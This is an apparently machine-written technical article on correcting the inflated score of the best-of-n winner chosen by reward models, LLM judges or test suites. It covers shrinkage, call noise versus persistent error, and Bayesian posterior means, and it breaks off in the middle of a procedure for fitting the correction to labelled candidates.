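# Correcting the inflated score of a selected AI output: shrinkage, fresh scoring, sample splitting and adjusted intervals

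## Why the highest-scoring candidate is overestimated

Systems built on large language models often generate several answers to the same request and keep only one. An automatic scorer, called an evaluator, usually makes the choice. The evaluator may be a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human comparisons of answers to score new ones, or an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions. For computer code, it is often a test suite, a set of checks with known results, and the score is the share of checks the program passes.

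Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use a scorer. It generates n candidates, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score, called the winner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes this method, also called rejection sampling or reranking, as one of the two usual ways to optimize a language model's answers against a reward model. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Programs that search for better prompts or code also include this selection step.

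The winner's score, which is the natural figure to report, is too high on average. Choosing the highest score is enough to cause this, even when the evaluator is neither generous nor harsh overall and nobody games the evaluator.

### Errors that cancel over all candidates do not cancel for the winner

Write each score as a sum:

score = true quality + error

True quality is what the evaluator ought to measure, such as correctness or a careful human rating. The error is everything else in the score, including luck in which checks the test suite contains, a judge's bias toward long answers, and random variation between runs. We assume that the error averages zero over all the candidates a system might generate.

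Suppose two candidates both have a true quality of 60, and the evaluator's error on each is +10 or −10 with equal chance. The four equally likely pairs of scores are (70, 70), (70, 50), (50, 70) and (50, 50). The errors average zero over all eight scores, but the higher scores in the four pairs are 70, 70, 70 and 50, which average 65. The winner's score is therefore 5 points too high on average.

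The result doesn't depend on these numbers or on any particular distribution, as long as the errors are independent of each other and of quality. A candidate's error is the score used for selection minus its true quality, so the winner's error is the amount by which it is overestimated. If everything is fixed except one candidate's error, that candidate wins only if its error is above some threshold, which depends on its own quality and the other scores. Errors average zero overall, so those above a threshold average zero or more. This is true of every candidate, so the winner's error also averages zero or more, and strictly more than zero whenever the errors affect which candidate wins.

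*Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) points out that when an LLM judge's grades vary from call to call, the highest observed score can rise with the number of candidates even if all of them have the same mean score. A developer who plots that rise will see an apparent improvement that comes only from noise in the grades.

Differences in true quality make the problem smaller, because they leave less for the errors to decide. In a simulation for *The optimizer's curse* (2006), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler chose the best-looking of three alternatives. With equal true values, the estimate for the chosen alternative was too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When the true values lay one standard deviation apart the excess was 0.54, and at three standard deviations it was 0.07. (These figures come from the correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. The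 original paper had 0.22 for the middle case, so it made the problem look much milder than it is.)

### The size of the overestimate

To get a formula, assume that true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and that the n candidates are independent of one another. Both variances are then part of the variance of the scores:

variance of scores = variance of true quality + variance of error

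How much of a candidate's lead in score should one expect to be real? For normal variables the answer is a fixed fraction, the reliability ratio:

reliability ratio = variance of true quality ÷ variance of scores

Both variances are calculated across candidates for one prompt. If a candidate scores 10 points above the mean, its expected true quality is above the mean by 10 times the reliability ratio. Gao and colleagues give the same expression and show that it approximately holds when errors are not normally distributed, provided that the errors stay within narrow bounds and quality is still normally distributed.

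The fraction applies to the winner too. Selection looks only at the scores, and with independent candidates the other scores carry no further information about the winner's quality once its own score is known. So what remains is to find out how high the winning score will be. If one draws n numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest has an expected value, call it κ(n), of about 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. Scores have their own mean and standard deviation, which gives:

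- winner's expected score = mean + κ(n) × standard deviation of scores
- winner's expected quality = mean + reliability ratio × κ(n) × standard deviation of scores
- expected overestimate = (1 − reliability ratio) × κ(n) × standard deviation of scores

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same result for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better.

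As a running example, suppose a system generates 16 independent candidates for one prompt. True quality has mean 60 and variance 100, and the evaluator's error has mean 0 and variance 100. The scores then have variance 200, a standard deviation of 14.1 and a reliability ratio of 0.5. The winning score lies on average 1.77 × 14.1 = 25.0 points above the mean, at 85.0. Half of that lead is real, so the expected quality is 72.5 and the overestimate is 12.5. With 4 or 100 candidates in place of 16, the figures are these (each rounded separately):

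| Candidates | κ(n) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 74.6 | 67.3 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 17.7 |

Going from 16 candidates to 100 raises the selected candidate's reported score by about 10.5 points but its true quality by only about 5.2. A perfect evaluator would have reached the same expected quality, 77.7, with 16 candidates.

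The square root of 2 ln n, a popular shortcut for κ(n), is inaccurate at these sizes. Hu and Tang note that it gives 1.67 for n = 4, instead of the correct 1.03. For n = 16, it would put the expected winning score of the running example at 93.3. The normal assumption also needs some care, because a score with a ceiling, such as the share of checks passed, can't have a normal distribution near the top of its range.

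An experiment by Hu and Tang shows how well the formula fits real scores. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, and scored every rewrite on 600 items that the rewriting loop never used. They then split those items into a small set for choosing each round's best rewrite and a remainder for estimating its true score, and compared the winner's lead over the round's average on both parts. The formula predicts the ratio of the true lead to the measured lead. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, its predictions were off by 0.064 on average when it assumed normally distributed effects, and by 0.034 when it used their actual distribution. The normal version overestimated reliability where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad. Because the formula's inputs came from the same data, this tests the arithmetic,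 not whether the formula can forecast an overestimate in advance. The fit is still fairly good, and the effect is large. With 16 items for selection, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

### What the overestimate does to the choice

Best-of-n selection can still improve quality even though the winner's score is inflated. In the running example, the winner has an expected quality of 72.5, compared with 60 for a candidate picked at random. The threshold argument also applies to quality. A candidate wins only if its quality is high enough, so the winner's quality averages at least the overall mean as long as error and quality are independent. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the same distinction for decision analysis, where the estimate of value is too optimistic but the decisions themselves may be fine.

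The shape of the errors affects how much better the winner is than a random candidate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to a goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, selecting on the measure does only mild harm. If it has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge merits, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values. Past some point, a higher score then predicts lower quality. If error depends on quality, for example because the judge overrates the worst answers most, the winner can be worse than a random candidate.

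Correcting the scores usually doesn't change which candidate is selected. One form of shrinkage multiplies each score's distance from the mean by the reliability ratio, which keeps the candidates in the same order if the ratio is the same for all of them. In the running example, the winner's score falls from 85 to 72.5 and the runner-up's from 80 to 70, so the winner still ranks first. The correction does change the score a developer reports, which can affect any decision that depends on the level of quality, such as whether to release the answer at all.

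When some scores are noisier than others, the highest-scoring candidate may not have the highest expected quality. Suppose one candidate scores 85 on an evaluation with error variance 300, and another scores 80 on one with error variance 25. Their reliability ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, and their expected qualities are about 66 and 76, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice.

The formula also assumes that candidates are independent, but answers from a single model to a single prompt rarely are. They tend to share an approach, and an evaluator that overrates the approach overrates all of them. Suppose that in the running example, half the variance of quality and half the variance of error are shared by all 16 candidates. The shared half shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. Selection depends only on the other half, and the expected winning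 score is only 17.7 points above the mean, about what six independent candidates would give. The expected overestimate falls to 8.8 points, and the gain in quality falls by the same proportion. In the extreme case, 16 identical answers scored by a reward model that always gives the same text the same score are equivalent to one candidate.

Half is a reasonable guess. In Hu and Tang's experiments, about 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to the individual rewrite. All the rewrites in a round shared the rest, because the loop compared each one with the same current instruction on the same items.

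A judge's pairwise accuracy also becomes a poorer guide to how well it selects as the number of candidates grows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of LLM judges on the work of research agents, found that judges were less accurate at picking out a verified answer when it had 4 to 7 flawed alternatives than when it had only one. Arithmetic alone would produce some drop, because the verified answer has to outscore every rival, and each extra rival is another chance for a large positive error.

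### Winner's curse, optimizer's curse, regressional Goodhart

The oldest of the names, "winner's curse", comes from the oil industry. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of Atlantic Richfield tried to explain why firms were earning so little on drilling rights won at auction. Their article coined the term, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. A firm's estimates of value could be right on average over all the tracts it bid on and still be too high for the tracts it won, because a firm tends to win the tracts it has overvalued. *On Competitive Bidding* later formally modeled this hypothesis and found that it held much more generally.

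In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) distinguishes two meanings of the term. The winning bid may exceed the value of the prize, so the firm loses money, or the prize may be worth less than the firm estimated, so the firm is disappointed even if it makes a profit. The overestimate of a best-of-n winner corresponds to the second meaning. The winning bid can be too high even when bidders underestimate the prize on average. In a classroom experiment that Thaler reports, students bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

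In an auction of this kind, many bidders estimate one value, whereas in best-of-n selection one evaluator estimates many. Best-of-n selection is closer to what Smith and Winkler named the "optimizer's curse" in 2006, in which an analyst estimates the worth of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate, and is disappointed on average. The auction has a reliability ratio of zero because the prize is worth the same to every bidder, so the winner's lead is entirely error.

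These names do not always refer to the same quantity. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, collects several definitions from the literature. One is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true mean, which is the overestimate as defined above. Another is the winner's estimate minus the true mean of the best available option, whether or not that option won. In the running example, the first is 12.5 points and the second is 7.3 (85.0 minus 77.7). The 5.2-point difference is regret, the quality lost by keeping the wrong candidate, and correcting the reported score cannot recover it.

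The term "regressional Goodhart" comes from work on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort these failures into four types, following an earlier list by Garrabrant. In the regressional type, selecting on a proxy selects for the goal and also "for the difference between the proxy and the goal". Their simple model defines the proxy as the goal plus normal noise, the same sum as above, but they keep everything over a threshold instead of the single highest score. They call the effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. In the other three types, the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down because extreme scores come from a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal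 (extremal), an intervention breaks the link between the two (causal), or another agent with different aims exploits the measure (adversarial).

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law, since the statistical relationship between proxy and goal continues to hold among the selected cases. This seems right as a point about terminology, and the stable relationship is also useful in practice. In the running example, an extra point of score predicts an extra half point of quality at 85 just as it does at 65, so a single ratio is enough to correct the winner's score. The model also implies that expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues saw true reward eventually fall as the proxy score rose, so they concluded that the noise broke the model's assumptions or that another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

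## Deciding what to estimate and measuring the evaluator's errors

Before correcting a winner's score, a developer has to decide what the corrected figure should describe. There are four common targets:

- this winner's quality, which matters to someone about to publish the answer or run the program
- the policy value, which is the average quality of what the selection rule returns over repeated use, and which matters to someone deciding whether to adopt the rule
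- the gain over a baseline, such as a single unselected answer
- the evaluator's own long-run average for the winner, meaning the average score it would give if it scored the same text many times

Suppose that in the running example one particular winner scores 95, ten points above the average winning score. Suppose also that 60 of the error variance of 100 comes from errors the evaluator would repeat, and 40 from random variation between calls. The four targets then have quite different values:

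| Target | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| This winner's quality | 60 + 0.5 × 35 | 77.5 |
| Policy value | 60 + 0.5 × 25 | 72.5 |
| This winner's gain over a random candidate | 77.5 − 60 | 17.5 |
| Evaluator's long-run average for this winner | 60 + 0.8 × 35 | 88 |

The last row uses 0.8 because 160 of the 200 units of score variance (100 from quality and 60 from repeated error) would recur on a new call. If the evaluator scored this answer another hundred times, the expected average would be about 88. The answer's expected quality would still be 77.5, though someone might take the average as confirmation that it is 88.

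The gain is easier to estimate in one respect, because subtracting the baseline's score removes any constant bias, such as an evaluator giving every answer 10 points too many. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) distinguishes this constant bias from bias that differs between the groups compared. Subtraction doesn't remove the winner's overestimate, since an unselected baseline has none. In the running example, the average winner outscores a random candidate by 25 points, twice the true gain.

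For the other targets, constant bias matters and can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese-language student essays on a scale of 0 to 1000. The judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal these offsets. Subtracting each judge's offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because it varied from essay to essay.

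### Call noise, persistent error and shared error

Once the offset is gone, the score has three parts:

score = true quality + persistent error + call noise

An evaluator's error consists of call noise, which varies each time it scores the same candidate, and persistent error, which stays the same. For example, a judge that overrates confident-sounding answers will overrate such an answer as much on the tenth call as on the first. If a second evaluator also overrates that answer, the persistent error they have in common is called shared error, and using both evaluators won't remove it.

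From here on, the running example has a persistent error variance of 60 and a call noise variance of 40. Each contributes to the winner's overestimate in proportion to its variance, so 7.5 of the average 12.5 points come from persistent error and 5 from call noise. If the developer averages k calls for every candidate before selecting, the error variance falls to 60 + 40/k. Four calls raise the reliability ratio from 0.5 to 0.59. Unlimited calls would raise it only to 0.625, and the winner's score would still be 8.4 points too high on average.

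The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Sunkavalli's judges scored each essay three times, so the variance of the scores could be split. The variance specific to each pairing of judge and essay was 3,471, and the variance between repeated calls was 1,877, a split of 65 to 35. The first figure leaves out any mistakes that all 12 judges made about an essay, so the persistent share was probably higher.

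### How much LLM judges disagree with themselves

You can measure call noise by scoring the same candidates several times with identical inputs, calculating the variance of each candidate's scores, and averaging these variances. With two calls per candidate, this average is half the mean squared difference between the two scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per item because a single run can't separate random variation from a judge's particular reaction to that item.

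How often a judge's verdict changes between repeated calls varies a good deal by task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, called two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times on each of 29 tasks. When picking the better of two good answers, the judges went against their own most common verdict on a task 13.6% of the time on average. The rate was 4% or 6% on the median task, depending on the judge, and 56% on the worst. The answers appeared in random order on each call, so some of these reversals reflect a preference for whichever came first. When the judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, variation between repeated calls made up 44.7% of the variance, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

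Other tests with three runs found similar results. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chat conversations, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in 61.3% of cases. More recent models did better on about 30 drug-discovery questions in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026). Their self-agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5. *ReFigBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 score 10,000 reconstructed scientific figures three times. The standard deviation of a figure's score between runs averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points, and 78% to 89% of the variance recurred, close to the 80% in the running example.

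Setting the judge's temperature (the randomness with which it picks its words) to zero reduces call noise but often leaves some. In Yagubyan's experiment, the reversal rate fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), three calls at temperature zero gave identical scores in only 68.6% of cases. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested 15 graded answers from a Thai bar exam at the same setting. It found Claude 4.6 Opus almost perfectly repeatable, with an agreement coefficient of 0.998, compared with 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

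A more repeatable score isn't necessarily more accurate. If the single score a judge gives at temperature zero is as far off as a typical random draw would be, call noise has become persistent error, which averaging repeated calls can't remove.

Individual scores can also be unstable when their average is stable. *ListQA* (2026) had a judge score three models' answers five times. No model's average varied by more than 0.0017, yet between 10% and 14% of items received different scores on different runs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge on a benchmark for comparing chat models. About 13% of prompt outcomes changed in one comparison, and about 19% changed between May and August. These errors largely cancel in a benchmark average, but not in the score of a best-of-n winner.

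### Why repeated scoring cannot reveal persistent error

Averaging a candidate's scores over many calls removes the call noise and leaves quality plus persistent error. In the running example, these averages have a variance of 160 across candidates, of which 100 is quality and 60 is error. The averages would look the same if quality had a variance of 160 and the judge made no persistent errors, or if all the candidates were equally good and the judge's persistent errors produced all the variation.

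The 55.3% of score variance that recurred is better read as an upper limit on the share due to differences in quality, since it also includes variance from every mistake the judge made consistently. Yagubyan attributes the full 55.3% to quality.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with humans. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average of nine human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. Disagreement among the humans can't explain these low correlations, because their ratings correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to stronger judges scoring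 better answers.

Some reliability statistics borrowed from psychology don't measure the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistent the yes-or-no items in a grading rubric are with one another. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring errors. A developer who saw only the first number might have blamed the judge for inconsistency that was a property of the answers.

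### Using trusted labels

To measure persistent error, one needs some independent source of truth, such as careful human ratings or known correct answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise calls a human-labeled calibration set essential for correcting a judge's bias. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a sample of prompts, take several candidates for each, and get a trusted label for every candidate.
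2. Subtract each label from the evaluator's score, then subtract the prompt's average difference.
3. Calculate the variance of what remains, dividing by n − 1 within each prompt. This is the sum of persistent error, call noise and error in the labels.
4. Subtract the call noise, divided by the number of calls averaged, and the variance of the label error.

With perfect labels and one call per candidate, step 3 gives 100 in the running example, and subtracting the call noise of 40 leaves the persistent error of 60. If the labels have an error variance of 30, step 3 gives 130, and a developer who treats them as perfect will estimate the persistent error as 90. Independent second ratings of the same answers can measure the label error, just as repeated calls measure call noise. The sample should contain ordinary candidates, because selection makes positive errors more common among the winners.

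One can measure the error two evaluators share by subtracting the same labels from each evaluator's scores and taking the covariance between the two sets of differences. Errors in the labels enter both sets, so their variance has to be subtracted here too. Without labels, the covariance between the evaluators' scores reflects both shared error and differences in quality, so strong agreement could mean that both are right or that both make the same mistakes.

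### A reward model, an LLM judge and a test suite

The same split looks different for each of the three common evaluators:

| Evaluator | Call noise | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic reward model | None | All of its error |
| LLM judge with random sampling | Variation between calls | Preferences and blind spots that recur |
| Fixed test suite | None, unless the tests themselves behave randomly | Luck in which tests it contains, and behavior no test covers |

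A deterministic reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If the evaluator in the running example were such a model, with the same total error variance of 100, its scores would not vary when repeated, and we might conclude that the reliability ratio was 1. The true ratio would still be 0.5, but we would need labels to find that out.

For a test suite, the two sources of persistent error need separate treatment. Suppose a program would pass 80% of all the tests the suite's authors might reasonably have written, and the suite is a random 50 of them. The share the program passes has a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points around 80%. This error is persistent because rerunning the suite gives the same share, but a new set of 50 tests from the same source would give a new error. Comparing the program's results on random halves of the existing suite gives a rough idea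 of how large the error is. All the candidates face the same tests, so part of the error is common to them and doesn't affect which one wins.

New tests from the same source don't reveal errors in behavior that the test writers never thought to test. A program that fails on empty input can pass any number of tests that don't include one. Finding this error requires a check from outside the suite, such as a careful code review or tests by someone with a different idea of what could go wrong.

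### The reliability ratio has to come from within prompts

Some prompts are easier than others, and an evaluator whose scores reflect this will look accurate over a whole dataset even if it is poor at distinguishing between answers to the same prompt. Suppose that average quality varies between prompts with a variance of 300, and that the scores in the running example capture these differences perfectly. Over all candidates for all prompts, quality then has a variance of 400 and the scores have a variance of 500, which gives a ratio of 0.8. A developer who used this ratio would correct a winning score of 85 to 80, when the right figure is 72.5.

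*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar gap in practice. The main test used four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored quality labels, which are only proxies for true quality.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variance was between prompts (81% for the labels and 74% for the scores), and best-of-n selection can't use it. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved 21.0% of the quality gain possible from always picking the best answer instead of a random one. The highest-scoring answer was the best one for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

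When scores are normally distributed and have no ties, the share of the gain recovered equals the within-prompt correlation. The running example has a within-prompt correlation of 0.71 (the square root of the reliability ratio), and its winner gains 12.5 of the 17.7 points that a perfect evaluator would gain. By this rule, GPT-5 should have recovered about 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt.

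Asking the judge to compare answers directly can recover some of the gain lost when it gives them tied scores. On 7,000 pairs of answers, separate scores recovered 21.1% of the possible gain and direct comparison recovered 61.2%, while the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. About 500 of these pairs were very easy because they included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both recovery figures. The advantage also didn't carry over to choosing among four answers by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini, direct comparison recovered 12.3% against 26.2% for separate scores, and with GPT-5 it recovered 68.6% against 79.8%. Those tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are reason enough to test the exact selection procedure one plans to use.

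Landesberg compared five judges on the same 500 prompts, and for all five the overall correlation exceeded the within-prompt correlation. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and recovered 69.4% of the possible gain. In a pilot closer to ordinary best-of-n, with four answers from one model to each prompt, the correlations were 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, and just 2.2% of the possible gain was recovered. That last figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

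The choice of candidates also affects how accurate the judge appears. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers. A labeled sample should therefore contain the kind of candidates the system generates.

Kim's judge performed even worse, on a task where a program can calculate true quality by comparing the output with a known correct table. When the judge chose among eight successive versions of each table, its choices were worse on average than the first versions on one dataset, and achieved 20% to 28% of the possible improvement on the other. These estimates varied by tens of percentage points when the judge scored the same versions again.

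The simple model of a score as quality plus independent error also fits Landesberg's figures poorly. Within a prompt, the judge's score rose by an average of only 0.18 points per extra point of labeled quality, where the model implies a full point. Together with the correlation of 0.27, this means that the labels varied more than the scores did. Dividing the variance of the labels by the variance of the scores gives a reliability ratio of about 2.2, which is impossible because the ratio can't exceed 1. The expected rise in quality per extra point of score is still meaningful, and is about 0.40 here. When the simple model holds, this slope equals the reliability ratio, and random errors in the labels don't bias it.

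## Shrinking a score with a prior and a labelled sample

Bayes' rule gives a corrected score and a measure of its uncertainty. It requires a prior distribution, which describes the true quality of candidates before anyone scores them. In the running example, the prior is normal with mean 60 and variance 100. Combining the prior with a candidate's score gives the posterior distribution, which describes that candidate's true quality given its score.

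### The posterior mean and variance

Let q be a candidate's true quality, m and V the prior mean and variance, s the score, and E the variance of the evaluator's error. The prior density of q is proportional to exp(−(q − m)²/2V). For a given q, the density of the score is proportional to exp(−(s − q)²/2E). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds their exponents. The sum is still quadratic in q, so the posterior is also normal, and completing the square gives its mean and variance:

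- posterior mean = m + (V ÷ (V + E)) × (s − m)
- posterior variance = V × E ÷ (V + E)

The fraction V ÷ (V + E) is the reliability ratio. The average winner scores 85, which gives a posterior mean of 60 + 0.5 × 25 = 72.5. The posterior variance is 100 × 100 ÷ 200 = 50, so the standard deviation is 7.1 and the winner's quality has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 65 and 80.

Neither formula includes the number of candidates. A score of 85 becomes 72.5 whether it was the highest of 4 or of 100. The formula still allows for selection, because the highest score tends to be higher when there are more candidates, and shrinkage takes more points off a higher score.

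### Why posterior means do not disappoint

In *The optimizer’s curse*, Smith and Winkler proved that picking the highest estimate disappoints on average even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the option's true value on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the proof by comparing the winner with the candidate that is truly best:

winner's score − winner's quality ≥ winner's score − best candidate's quality ≥ best candidate's score − best candidate's quality

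The first step holds because the best candidate is at least as good as the winner, and the second because the winner scored at least as high as the best candidate. Which candidate is best doesn't depend on the scores, so the last difference averages zero. The winner's overestimate therefore averages zero or more. Unlike the earlier threshold argument, this proof also works when the candidates' errors are correlated.

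Smith and Winkler's remedy is to calculate each candidate's posterior mean, which is its expected quality given all the scores, and choose the candidate with the highest. Because the scores determine which candidate wins, knowing the winner adds no information beyond the scores, so the gap between the winner's quality and its posterior mean averages zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that this rule chooses at least as well, on average, as picking the highest raw score.

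The guarantee depends on the prior matching the candidates the system really generates, because the theorem averages over qualities drawn from the prior. The same post gives the example of a very flat prior, which treats all levels of quality as about equally likely. The posterior means are then almost identical to the raw scores, so the theorem seems to imply that selection doesn't inflate raw scores. That conclusion doesn't apply to real candidates, whose quality varies less widely than the prior assumes. Ben-Haim raises the practical question of where the distributions are supposed to come from.

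### When some scores are noisier than others

A lower-scoring candidate can be the better choice if its score is less noisy, as an earlier example showed. The posterior variances also measure how certain that choice is. Suppose candidate A scores 88 with an error variance of 200, and candidate B scores 80 with an error variance of 50, perhaps because B faced four times as many randomly chosen tests.

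| Candidate | Score | Error variance | Reliability ratio | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 200 | 0.33 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 0.67 | 73.3 | 33.3 |

B is the better choice, and A would need a score of 100 to be an equally good one. The expected difference in quality is 4 points with a standard deviation of 10, so there is only about a 66% probability that B is actually better.

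Here, a mistake in the prior can lead to the wrong choice as well as the wrong estimate. If quality had a variance of 400 instead of 100, the posterior means would be 78.7 for A and 77.8 for B, so A would be the better choice. A would also be better if the prior mean were above 72, because A's score is less precise and a higher prior mean would therefore raise its posterior mean more than B's.

### Dawid's selection paradox

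Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that Bayesian analysis makes no extra correction when someone has picked the largest of several estimates, though many statisticians expect one. The posterior already takes account of all the data, including the scores that decided the choice, so a candidate's posterior is the same whether it was chosen in advance or because of its score.

In the running example, the shrunken score of 72.5 therefore needs no further correction. A developer who also subtracts the expected overestimate of 12.5 corrects twice and gets 60, the expected quality of a candidate picked at random.

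Dawid accepted the logic but thought the result should make Bayesians examine their priors more closely. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains what the usual normal prior assumes. Someone who knows its mean and variance is in effect already comparing the winner with infinitely many candidates, so the few actual rivals add no information. To show how much knowledge this requires, Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, drew true values from a normal prior. Even 1,000 of them gave only a fair picture of the distribution.

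The rule depends entirely on the prior. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 true effects, measured each with noise, and selected the 932 that looked most clearly different from zero. When the prior was the distribution that had generated the effects, 95% posterior intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected effects. With a flat prior, the intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all the effects but only 65.4% of the selected ones.

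The running example shows how mistakes in the prior affect the corrected figure for a winner that scored 85:

| Assumed prior mean | Assumed prior variance | Corrected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 72.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 | 67.5 | −5.0 |
| 70 | 100 | 77.5 | +5.0 |
| 60 | 50 | 68.3 | −4.2 |
| 60 | 200 | 76.7 | +4.2 |
| 60 | Infinite (flat prior) | 85.0 | +12.5 |

A wrong prior mean shifts every candidate's corrected score, including the winner's, by the same amount. The effect of a wrong prior variance depends on selection. For a random candidate, the error averages zero because the average score equals the prior mean of 60. For the winner, assuming a prior variance of 200 makes the corrected score too high by an average of 4.2 points with 16 candidates and 5.9 points with 100. In a comment on Senn's 2013 post, Dawid wrote more generally that selection can leave the sensitivity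 to the prior "enormously inflated".

#### Replies to the objection

Senn's solution is to treat the prior mean as uncertain too. The other candidates' scores then matter because they help estimate the average quality. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that average quality varies between prompts around 60 with a variance of 300. If the 16 scores for a prompt average 70, a winning score of 85 shrinks to 77.3. If they average 50, it shrinks to 67.7. This removes much of the dependence on a guessed mean, but you still have to decide how much quality varies between and within prompts. Senn finds it disturbing that the result can depend heavily on this choice.

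Yekutieli answers that some kinds of selection do require an adjustment. In his example, students' true ability has mean 0 and variance 1, a test measures it with an error variance of 1, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should expect an ability of 0.5, the ordinary posterior mean.

Now suppose that a student with fixed ability retakes the test until the score passes the threshold. García Rasines's *Selective Inference* describes this as drawing a parameter once and then redrawing the data until they meet the condition for selection. Weak students then pass as often as strong ones, but they need more luck. For the same score of 1, the expected ability is only 0.10.

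Best-of-n selection is like the professor's case, because each candidate has its own quality and its own score. The second case arises when a developer has an LLM judge score one answer repeatedly and keeps the highest score. With the running example's call noise variance of 40, the highest of 16 scores for a random answer averages 71.2. The ordinary formula would reduce this to 65.6, but the answer's expected quality is 60.

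Some statisticians would adjust more often than this. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, argue that Bayesian conclusions generally need an adjustment for selection to be approximately valid over repeated samples. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, proposes conditioning the posterior on selection having occurred, and shows that this amounts to changing the prior. For best-of-n, the case for adjusting seems weak when the prior accurately describes the system's candidates, because ordinary posterior means are then right on average for winners too, but it is much stronger when the prior is a guess.

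### Fitting the correction to labeled candidates

A labeled sample can replace the guess. The posterior mean is the average quality of candidates with a given score, and a regression of labels on scores estimates this average directly. It doesn't require separate estimates of the prior variance and the error variance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose prompts at random from those the system will face, and label several randomly chosen candidates for each.
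2. Subtract each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels. Multiply each score difference by the matching label difference and add up the products, then divide by the sum of the squared score differences. The result is the slope.
3. Check whether the fitted line predicts the labels of high scorers that played no part in fitting it.
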